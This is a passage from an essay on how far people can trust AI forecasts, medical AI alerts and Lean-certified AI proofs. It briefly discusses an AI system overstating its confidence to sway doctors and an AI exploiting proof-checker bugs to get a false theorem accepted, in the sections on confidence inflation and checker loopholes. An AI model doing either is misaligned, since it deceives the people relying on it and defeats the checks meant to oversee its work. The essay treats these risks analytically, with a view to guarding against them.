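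Doubting a forecaster also doesn't justify ignoring it. Suppose Alexander's own estimate for the treaty had been 10%, and he thought there was a 30% chance that the question was outside the systems' competence. If he used his own estimate in that case and the systems' average of 1.6% otherwise, his final estimate should have been about 4%. To stay near 10%, he would have had to be almost certain that the systems' record was irrelevant.

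People can guard against making excuses for rejecting a forecast by deciding, before they see it, whether to trust the forecaster on that kind of question. If the systems had given the treaty a 60% chance, its supporters might well have quoted the figure. Someone who would have accepted 60% can't reasonably reject 1% on the grounds that the question is too unusual. Rejecting a forecast is more reasonable when the recipient knows a specific fact that the forecaster doesn't, such as a confidential offer from one of the governments, or when the forecaster has repeatedly erred in the same direction on similar questions.

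An overall record can hide errors in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subjects, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Methods that make a forecaster accurate on ordinary questions may cause errors on unusual ones. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is good advice for Metaculus questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no, but it could make a forecaster too sceptical about a fast-changing field.

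Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability*, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts about quantities with accelerating growth that might suddenly change course, such as cases in an epidemic. The models had to give probabilities for various future values, not just a single best guess. The more capable models may have recognised the growth and become too confident that it would continue. AI progress may be such a quantity. If so, a better general record could be a poor guide to which forecaster will predict it best.

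If an AI system makes 1,000 forecasts about the next three months, all of them can be checked within three months, but its forecasts about 2040 cannot be checked for years. By the time enough long-range forecasts have resolved to form a useful record, the systems that made them will be obsolete. Anyone deciding whether to trust a new system's forecasts about 2040 therefore has to rely on its short-range record or on an older system's long-range record.

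### Predicting what would happen if

People often can't decide what to do from a probability alone. The treaty's supporters might reasonably have continued even if they had accepted the 2% figure. They needed to know how much their campaign changed the chance. The campaign might be worth the money if it raised the chance from 0.2% to 2%, but probably not if it raised it from 1.9% to 2%.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. AI companies offer such forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the institute's experts think AI systems still do worse on these questions than top superforecasters, but expect gradual improvement.

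Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a bad scare about AI this year and that a treaty is much more likely after one. The table gives the chance of a serious AI accident in the following year.

| | Chance of a treaty | Chance of an accident with a treaty | Chance of an accident without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scare this year (10%) | 40% | 20% | 30% |
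| No scare (90%) | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The treaty lowers the risk whether or not there is a scare. But governments would mostly sign it after a scare, when accidents are more likely anyway. An accurate forecaster will therefore put the chance of an accident at 17% if there is a treaty and 7% if there isn't. A minister who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the treaty was dangerous.

The minister needs a causal forecast of the difference the treaty itself would make. If we hold the chance of a scare at 10% and change only the treaty, the risk of an accident is 4.7% with the treaty and 7.5% without it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI forecaster could do this on a larger scale by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but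 not for a computer. At least one company does something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. It can also go wrong if the system leaves out a circumstance that matters, as the minister's two numbers left out the scare.

Nor can anyone check such a forecast by its outcome in the usual way, because nobody can replay history without the treaty.

### Replaying a simulated world

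Researchers can replay a computer game, as players can replay Go. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A forecaster gets a report on the world at turn 60 and predicts what happens later. The computer has already played those later turns, but the forecaster can't see them. Since the world is newly made, the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

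To test a causal forecast, researchers can load the saved game, change one thing, such as whether two civilisations sign a peace treaty, and play on. By repeating this many times with the treaty and many times without it, they can measure the treaty's effect and compare it with the forecast.

Replaying a game also lets researchers check forecasts of small probabilities. In the real world, the US and China will either sign the treaty or not, and either way we would learn little about whether 2% was a good estimate. In a game, researchers can play on from the same turn 1,000 times. An event with a 2% chance should happen about 20 times, and almost always between 11 and 29, while an event with a 5% chance should happen about 50 times. Researchers can therefore easily distinguish a correct forecast of 2% from one that should have been 5%.

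These tests can show whether an AI forecaster confuses causes with coincidences, and whether it judges rare events correctly in the game. They can't reveal a mistaken belief about the Chinese government, and they don't establish that a system which reasons well about simulated wars will reason well about real ones. Alexander suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in the game and in the world, even though the world is harder to predict. If this guess is right, the game would be useful for finding the drop.

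### Looking for contradictions

People can also test a forecaster on the question they care about before the outcome is known, by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. If a system gives a treaty a 3% chance of being signed by 2030 and a 2% chance of being signed by 2035, at least one of the estimates is wrong, because a treaty signed by 2030 will also have been signed by 2035.

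Other contradictions are harder to spot. Suppose a system gives the treaty a 2% chance overall. It also gives a 20% chance of a major AI accident happening first, and gives the treaty a 30% chance after an accident and a 1% chance without one. Those last three numbers imply an overall chance of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%. The four forecasts can't all be right, and someone could guarantee a profit by betting against them in the right proportions. The check doesn't show which number is wrong, but the recipient learns that the 2% is less reliable than it looked and can ask the system to reconsider.

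Daniel Paleka and colleagues found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that language models with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. These checks can therefore provide early evidence about a forecaster's quality, but they cannot detect an error that affects all its answers in the same way. A system that wrongly assumed AI progress would stop in 2027 could give consistent answers about treaties, accidents and mathematical proofs, and nearly all of them might be wrong. Training a system to pass the checks could also teach it to make its forecasts consistent without making them more accurate.

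### Whether foresight has a ceiling

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that human performance is already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If they are right, an AI forecaster that strongly disagrees with the best human teams will usually be wrong.

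The forecaster and researcher Daniel Reeves makes a similar argument from a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3% to 6%, so perhaps there was little left to predict. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues keep teams evenly matched. The markets' Brier score in that study was about 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time, while Metaculus professionals beat that baseline by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

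Alexander then used three analogies to estimate how much room for improvement was left. One of them assumed that the best human forecasters fall as far short of perfection as chess grandmasters do. By his estimates, if a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. These figures are very rough, and he calls some of the arithmetic napkin maths. He still put the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

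A small average improvement could still include some startling predictions. A system could average 54% by moving every forecast from 50% to 54%, or by leaving nine in ten at 50% and raising the tenth to 90%. In the second case, its most valuable forecasts would look badly wrong to everyone who trusted the market.

The 2026 results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction so far, because the bots caught up with the professionals but did not pass them. The results would also fit if the bots were still improving and happened to reach the professionals' level that year. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points to about 1 between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, and the further change by the summer was too small to distinguish from chance. Two seasons of close results are not enough to show whether the bots have reached a limit or will improve further.

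The Millennium forecast suggests that human and AI forecasters could still be more accurate on some subjects, because their error probably wasn't all due to chance. People at OpenAI and Anthropic who had watched unreleased models work on hard mathematics could presumably have given a better estimate than 5%. A forecaster with the same public information might also have done better by giving less weight to how slowly mathematics had progressed.

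In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that the advantage of greater intelligence should shrink as plans get longer. They accepted that AI might far surpass people at tasks with quick results. But in their view the real world is chaotic, so small unknowns grow until even a much better mind can hardly predict the results of its actions. People with good short-range AI tools could therefore compete with an AI that plans years ahead. AlphaGo's move 37 paid off about a hundred moves later, but Go has fixed rules and no outside events.

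The 2026 results hardly test this argument, because most of the questions were about the next few months. A better test would be to ask the same strong and weak forecasters about next month, next year and the next decade. If Barak and Edelman are right, the gap in accuracy between strong and weak forecasters should narrow as the questions move further into the future.

The limit may also depend on what someone wants to predict. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, but forecasters can often tell whether the Pacific is heading for a big El Niño, a warming of its waters that affects weather around the world. Similarly, an AI adviser might be unable to predict which government will be in office in ten years, but still correctly predict that a dam will silt up by then.

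## Medical AI findings that doctors overrule

Some medical AI systems predict cancer from scans that looked normal to a radiologist. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, but within a few years it will be clear whether the patient developed cancer. Researchers can therefore test these systems on old scans of people whose later health they know.

*Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes one such system, REDMOD. Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it. The researchers collected CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) from 219 people who were diagnosed with the disease 3 to 36 months later. Radiologists had seen no sign of it on these scans at the time. The researchers compared these with scans from 1,243 people who did not develop the disease within about three years, according to BMJ Group,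 whose journal *Gut* published the study.

The researchers trained REDMOD on about two-thirds of the scans and tested it on the rest. In the test, it flagged 73% of the people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who reviewed the same scans without knowing the outcomes spotted 39%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%, though there were few such scans. REDMOD also flagged about 19% of the people who stayed well. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms in some comparisons, according to *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* in GI & Hepatology News.

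REDMOD outlines the pancreas, measures 40 image features, mostly of texture, and turns them into a risk score. Ajit Goenka, the Mayo Clinic radiologist who led the work, says this information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception". A doctor therefore can't check the reasons for an alert by looking at the scan, and the patient could die if the doctor waits to see whether the alert was right. The doctor has to judge the alert by how accurate REDMOD has been in the past.

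### What an alert should change

Suppose doctors used REDMOD on 10,000 people over 50 who had recently developed diabetes, which is sometimes an early sign of pancreatic cancer. In one group of such patients described in *Metabolic Syndrome and Pancreatic Cancer*, 0.82% received a diagnosis of the cancer within three years. If REDMOD worked as well as it did in the test, these would be the results:

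| | Cancer within three years | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 1,875 | 3.1% |
| Not flagged | 22 | 8,043 | 0.3% |

When an AI flags a pancreas that looks normal to the doctor, the patient is probably healthy, since about 31 of every 32 flagged patients are. But the patient's risk is almost four times what it was before the scan and 11 times that of a patient without an alert. The doctor may therefore be wrong to do nothing, even though the alert is probably a false alarm.

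REDMOD's sensitivity of 73% was measured only on scans that had looked normal to a radiologist, so a scan's normal appearance is not a good reason to lower the 3.1% much further. But if radiologists take a careful second look, spot 39% of the flagged cancers and wrongly suspect none of the healthy patients, the risk for a patient whose scan still looks normal falls to about 2%.

The chance that a flagged person has cancer also depends on who gets the scan, even if REDMOD is equally accurate in every group. In the test, about one person in eight later fell ill, so 36% of the flagged people had cancer. Doctors can select diabetic patients at higher risk with the ENDPAC score, which combines age with changes in weight and blood sugar. In the validation study that found the 0.82% risk, 3.6% of those with a high score developed the cancer within three years, and for such patients an alert from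 REDMOD would mean a 13% risk. But *Determining the feasibility of calculating pancreatic cancer risk scores* cites later studies in which only 2.0% to 2.6% of high scorers developed it, which would lower the risk after an alert to 7% to 9%. *New-Onset Diabetes as a Red Flag for Pancreatic Cancer* puts the figure for high scorers below 1% in outside tests, and an alert would then mean a risk of less than 4%.

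Doctors have not yet agreed on what to do after an alert. Goenka suggests closer monitoring, another kind of imaging, or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat to take a tissue sample. Among the 10,000 diabetic patients, doctors would have to follow up 1,935 people to reach the 60 with cancer.

### The alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors at a hospital in Ningbo, China, already decide whether to act on alerts from PANDA, an AI system that looks for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken for other reasons. Researchers affiliated with the technology company Alibaba developed it. Wang reports in the New York Times article *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* that the system had analysed more than 180,000 scans since November 2024 and issued about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 of these needed follow-up, and they found about two dozen cancers,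 14 of them at an early stage.

The doctors therefore overruled nearly four alerts in five. Many of those alerts were probably wrong, since PANDA sometimes flags an inflamed pancreas as cancer. The hospital would have to follow those 1,100 patients for several years to find out whether the doctors overruled the right ones. If 1% of them had cancer, the doctors would have dismissed 11 cases, nearly half as many as they found.

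Zhu Kelei, who heads the pancreatic department, says PANDA saved lives. That is plausible, because PANDA flagged several patients whose scans had not worried anyone before. However, the hospital had no comparison group, and *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, found no study showing that such imaging systems lead to earlier diagnosis or longer survival. Goenka worries about harm from false alarms, which may have put hundreds of healthy people in Ningbo through frightening, unnecessary tests.

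### Drawing lots over an alert

*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that tested what happens when doctors act on an AI alert and when they don't. An AI tool analysed the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 59,810 women whose results were normal, and rated 4,555 of them as at high risk of a hidden cancer. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, and the researchers randomly chose about half to be offered an MRI scan, which is more sensitive than a mammogram. The others continued with ordinary screening.

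Over 27 months, the researchers counted delayed detections, meaning cancers that were found between screenings, were larger than 15 millimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. These rates correspond to roughly 17 women without the extra MRI and 3 with it.

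The women who did not get an MRI show what happens when doctors ignore the tool. Their rate was about nine times that of the women the tool had rated as low risk, so the tool detected something that the radiologists missed. The random draw also lets us compare acting on the alert with ignoring it in similar patients. Replaying AlphaGo's game from move 37 would allow the same kind of comparison for its choice of move.

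The doctors only had to accept that a woman should have an MRI, not that she had cancer. If she did, they could often see the tumour for themselves on this better scan. Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, includes the trial's interim results. Of the 559 women who had the MRI, 36 had cancer, or about 1 in 15. An earlier Dutch trial that selected women for their dense breast tissue found cancer in about 1 in 60. Among 10,000 women with normal mammograms, the Swedish tool would flag about 700. If they all had an MRI, the scans would reveal about 45 cancers, and about 120 women would need further tests.

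The trial may overstate the benefit of acting on an alert. A quarter of the invasive tumours that MRI found measured 17 millimetres or more. Those tumours alone would push the rate of delayed detections above 4.8 per 1,000, so the count apparently left out cancers that the extra MRI found. It is also too early to know whether the scans prevented deaths. The tool is not yet approved for routine use.

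Goenka's group plans to test REDMOD in a trial called AI-PACED. The National Cancer Institute lists the trial as active at the Mayo Clinic, where people with new diabetes and a high ENDPAC score can have three CT scans over a year, each analysed with AI. The researchers will count the false alarms and the follow-up tests they lead to. But participants choose whether to have the scans, so any difference in how early doctors find their cancers may partly reflect who volunteers.

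AI can also help radiologists with tumours they can see. In MASAI, another randomised Swedish trial, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. The ASCO Post reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' workload by 44% without more false alarms. The radiologists could judge each marked area by eye, which nobody can do with REDMOD's texture measurements.

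### Good advice that doctors don't use

Doctors don't always benefit from good advice, even when they can examine the evidence themselves. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The predictions improved their accuracy when the system was confident but reduced it when the system was uncertain.

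The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than either opinion alone. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, hospitals should usually assign each case to a radiologist or to the AI, not both.

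In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap with GPT-4, then among the best language models. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Overruling good advice can't explain the whole gap. The researchers gave GPT-4 each full case with carefully written instructions, while the doctors typed their own questions, so some doctors may never have seen the answers that would have earned 92%. GPT-4 also needed someone to examine the patients and choose the relevant facts first.

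Later trials had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested a chatbot that gave its own diagnosis and pointed out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% without the chatbot, 82% when they gave their own opinion first, and 85% when they saw the chatbot's opinion first. The chatbot alone scored 90%. The two trials used different cases, so we can't compare their scores directly, but how doctors receive advice seems to affect how much they gain from it.

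A simple calculation shows how overruling an AI system can produce such a gap. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of yes-or-no diagnoses and an AI system about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of cases, and the AI will be right in three-quarters of those. A doctor who can't tell when the AI is right, and keeps their own diagnosis in 70% of the disagreements, will be right about 80% of the time overall, which is better than working alone but well below the AI. To do better than the AI, the doctor has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

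### Wrong advice that doctors accept

Doctors also accept wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

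Training in the use of AI does not fully protect doctors from following wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. One group could consult AI advice with no deliberate errors, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%.

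Doctors who judge AI advice by how plausible it looks are poorly protected against plausible errors and likely to miss the most surprising correct findings. A radiologist may accept a wrong rating one step away from their own because it looks like an ordinary difference of opinion, and may also reject a correct prediction of cancer from a normal-looking scan because it seems absurd. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can miss an AI system's errors and add their own, which is a problem for laws that rely on a person to review AI output.

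### Why distant advice carries less weight

Psychologists have studied this behaviour with simpler questions. In typical experiments by the Israeli psychologist Ilan Yaniv, people estimated the date of a historical event, saw another person's estimate and then gave a final answer. The weight of the advice is the share of the distance that they moved towards it:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

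Someone who first guesses 1850, hears an adviser say 1900 and settles on 1865 has given the advice a weight of 30%. If neither person knows more than the other, the weight should usually be 50%. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice taking in decision making*, found that people favour their own opinion, and average weights of about 30% are common in such studies. They explain that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A radiologist can see that the pancreas looks normal, but REDMOD's reasons are 40 measurements that mean little to a person.

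In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. Advice still made their answers more accurate, though less than it could have. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze and colleagues (2015) tested a wider range of distances and found that people gave the most weight to advice at moderate distances, and less to advice that was closer or further away. Very close advice did make people more confident in their estimates.

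It can be reasonable to discount advice that is far from the recipient's own judgment, because a surprising claim is evidence that the adviser is unreliable. But if the adviser is known to be more accurate than the recipient, a large disagreement is more likely to be the recipient's mistake. Specialists may find this especially hard to accept. Logg and colleagues (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts in forecasting gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

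### Making the AI sound more certain

If people give good advice too little weight, a developer could compensate by making the AI sound more certain than it is. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes an experiment in which Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou at Stanford University tried this. Groups of 50 people answered either-or questions, such as whether a painting was from the Renaissance or the Romantic period, and stated how confident they were. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. About half the participants saw overstated confidence, such as 80% when the system's real confidence was 70%.

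Overstating the AI's confidence improved people's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task, and made them more confident in their correct answers. People tended to ignore advice given with 60% to 70% confidence but often changed their minds at 80% to 90%. The AI was usually better at these tasks than they were, so they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its errors. Participants in Britain and the United States responded the same way.

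This remedy is more dangerous in medicine. On an either-or question, exaggeration doesn't change which answer the AI gives, but a doctor often has several options, and the right one depends on how high the risk is. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, an AI system estimates 60%, and both estimates deserve equal weight, so the best estimate is 35%. A doctor who gives the AI a weight of only 30% will estimate 25%, and may decide against a test that is worthwhile only when the risk is above 30%. If the AI exaggerates and reports 93%, this doctor will estimate 35% and order the test. But a colleague who already weighted the AI correctly will now put the chance of cancer above 50%, and may recommend an operation.

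Exaggeration also makes the adviser's record harder to use. A doctor who notices that only 60 of every 100 patients with a "93%" alert have cancer will start to discount the figure, and the developer will have to exaggerate even more to get the same response. Doctors will then not believe the AI when a patient's risk really is 93%. A mistaken or misaligned system can also use overstated confidence to get people to follow bad advice.

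Zou argues that an honest adviser whom people ignore also does harm, and that some errors are inevitable when fallible people make the final decision. He and his colleagues recommend overstatement only for AI systems that advise people, and only under certain conditions. But the exaggeration would work only if doctors didn't know about it, or at least didn't correct for it.

Along with each alert, a hospital could instead show doctors how many of the last 1,000 flagged patients with normal-looking scans turned out to have cancer, including those whose alerts a doctor had dismissed. For REDMOD in patients with new diabetes, the number might be about 30. Many doctors would still give this number too little weight, but it would give them a reason to arrange another scan without suggesting that the patient probably had cancer.

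## Checking AI-found mathematics without understanding it

A doctor can't check REDMOD's reasons for an alert, because its 40 measurements mean little to a person. In mathematics, a computer can check an AI system's reasoning even when nobody understands it. In 2026 this let mathematicians accept proofs of famous conjectures before anyone had followed the arguments.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first impression that the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". He was still fairly sure that it was correct, because it came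 with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

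1. The number a is even, so a = k + k for some whole number k (definition of "even").
2. The number b is even, so b = m + m for some whole number m (same definition).
3. Therefore a + b = (k + k) + (m + m) (replacing equals with equals).
4. This equals (k + m) + (k + m) (rules for rearranging sums).
5. Therefore a + b is even (definition of "even" again).

At each step, the checker tests whether the rule produces the new line from the earlier ones. It only compares symbols, so the test requires no understanding of even numbers. If step 4 ended in (k + m) + k, no rule would produce that line and the checker would reject the proof. Lean's steps are smaller than these, but long proofs can reuse theorems from Mathlib, a shared library that contains nearly 300,000.

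A proof checker tests every step of a proof, while the judge in an AI debate checks one disputed step and has to hope it was the right one. Testing every step matters because AI-written proofs can be very long. If a proof had 17 million lines, a person who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish it. Even if only one line in a million were wrong, it would contain about 17 errors.

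### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker establishes that a proof proves a particular formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone translates it as follows:

For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2.

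An AI system could prove this by using the same prime for p and q. Euclid showed that there is always a prime larger than N, and a prime differs from itself by 0, which is at most 2, so the checker accepts the proof. Every step is correct, but the translator forgot to require that p and q be different, so the AI has only proved that there are infinitely many primes.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives another example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a careless translation of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it, which might lead someone to notice the mistake. The twin prime mistake is more dangerous because it makes the statement easier to prove.

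An expert would spot either mistake in a minute, but some statements are much longer. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state it. An AI company proved a classification theorem whose essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had worked.

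People can also misunderstand which theorem Lean has checked. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code next to the paper could easily have assumed it did.

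### Loopholes in the checker

Lean also lets an author leave gaps in a proof. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) shows that the word "sorry" can stand in for any missing proof until a mathematician fills it in. Anyone checking a finished proof has to make sure no gaps or extra assumptions remain.

The checker might have a bug. A small program called the kernel checks all Lean proofs, and past bugs in it have let people prove that 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI systems became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He had not seen an AI do this unless somebody told it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. The checkers could still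 share a flaw in Lean's logic, so Breitner created one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

These loopholes determine how much a certificate should change a reader's mind. Suppose again that a claim has a 2% chance of being true. An AI system produces an accepted proof for half of the true claims and, because of a bad translation or a bug, for one in 10,000 of the false ones. Out of a million claims, Lean would accept 10,000 true ones and 98 false ones, so an accepted claim is 99% likely to be true. The endorsement of an adviser who was right 98% of the time raised the probability of the same claim only to 50%.

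The adviser's honesty also matters much less here. A dishonest adviser can assert a surprising falsehood as easily as an honest one can assert a surprising truth, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false step. It can only search for loopholes. If it found one for 1 in 100 false claims, Lean would accept 9,800 false claims, and an accepted claim would be about as likely to be false as true. The record so far is reassuring. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November 20, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed.

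### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson had recently faced this question about one of his own conjectures. Quantum computers can solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can, usually by exploiting a hidden pattern in the input. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could have a similar advantage on random inputs, which almost never contain such patterns.

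The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof and explains the mathematics in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The input is a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit at each look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits, meaning no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one if it can estimate this polynomial's value by reading only a few bits.

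To do so it should read the bits that matter most. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI uses the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02. The computer should therefore read x₄ first, substitute the result into the polynomial, and look for the most influential bit in what remains. It can stop when the unread bits hardly affect the value.

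The conjecture is that if the degree-d polynomial stays between 0 and 1 but varies substantially, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of 1/d, however many bits there are. Even with a million bits, the influence couldn't be spread so thinly that no bit is worth reading. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer never needs exponentially more looks than a quantum one on most random inputs.

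In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but the proof turned out to be wrong. Before the error was found, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he had not yet studied their 19 pages carefully, but that the paper looked "very approachable and clear".

PSI's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run in 2026, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice. In the final version, the guaranteed influence is about 1/d⁶, so doubling the degree d divides it by about 64.

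PSI published the proof on November 6. Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it, because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already read and understood it. Four of these experts, who had proved a special case in August, had written an exposition for other researchers. They told PSI that in the proof "everything is brought together in a rather magical way."

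Aaronson's two reasons complement each other. Lean would catch a faulty step that careful readers might miss, as some presumably did in 2019. The experts could tell whether the formal theorem was the one Aaronson and Ambainis had in mind, and could explain to others why it was true. But this result was fairly easy to trust, since Aaronson had always expected the conjecture to be true.

People can draw the wrong practical conclusion even from a certified theorem. The proof rules out only one kind of advantage for quantum computers, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and most experts already doubted that advantage existed. It has no effect on the quantum method for factoring numbers. But one computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the proof meant the end of the dream of quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can do things ordinary ones can't. An investor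 who sold shares in a quantum computing company because of that post would have relied on a wrong interpretation of a correct theorem.

### Proofs that take longer to understand

A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can focus near the centre. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, describes how much weaker this concentration is when averaged over a period of time. An OpenAI model wrote a proof on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026). When OpenAI released the proof on October 26, it described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026), a note explaining the argument to specialists, appeared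 in November.

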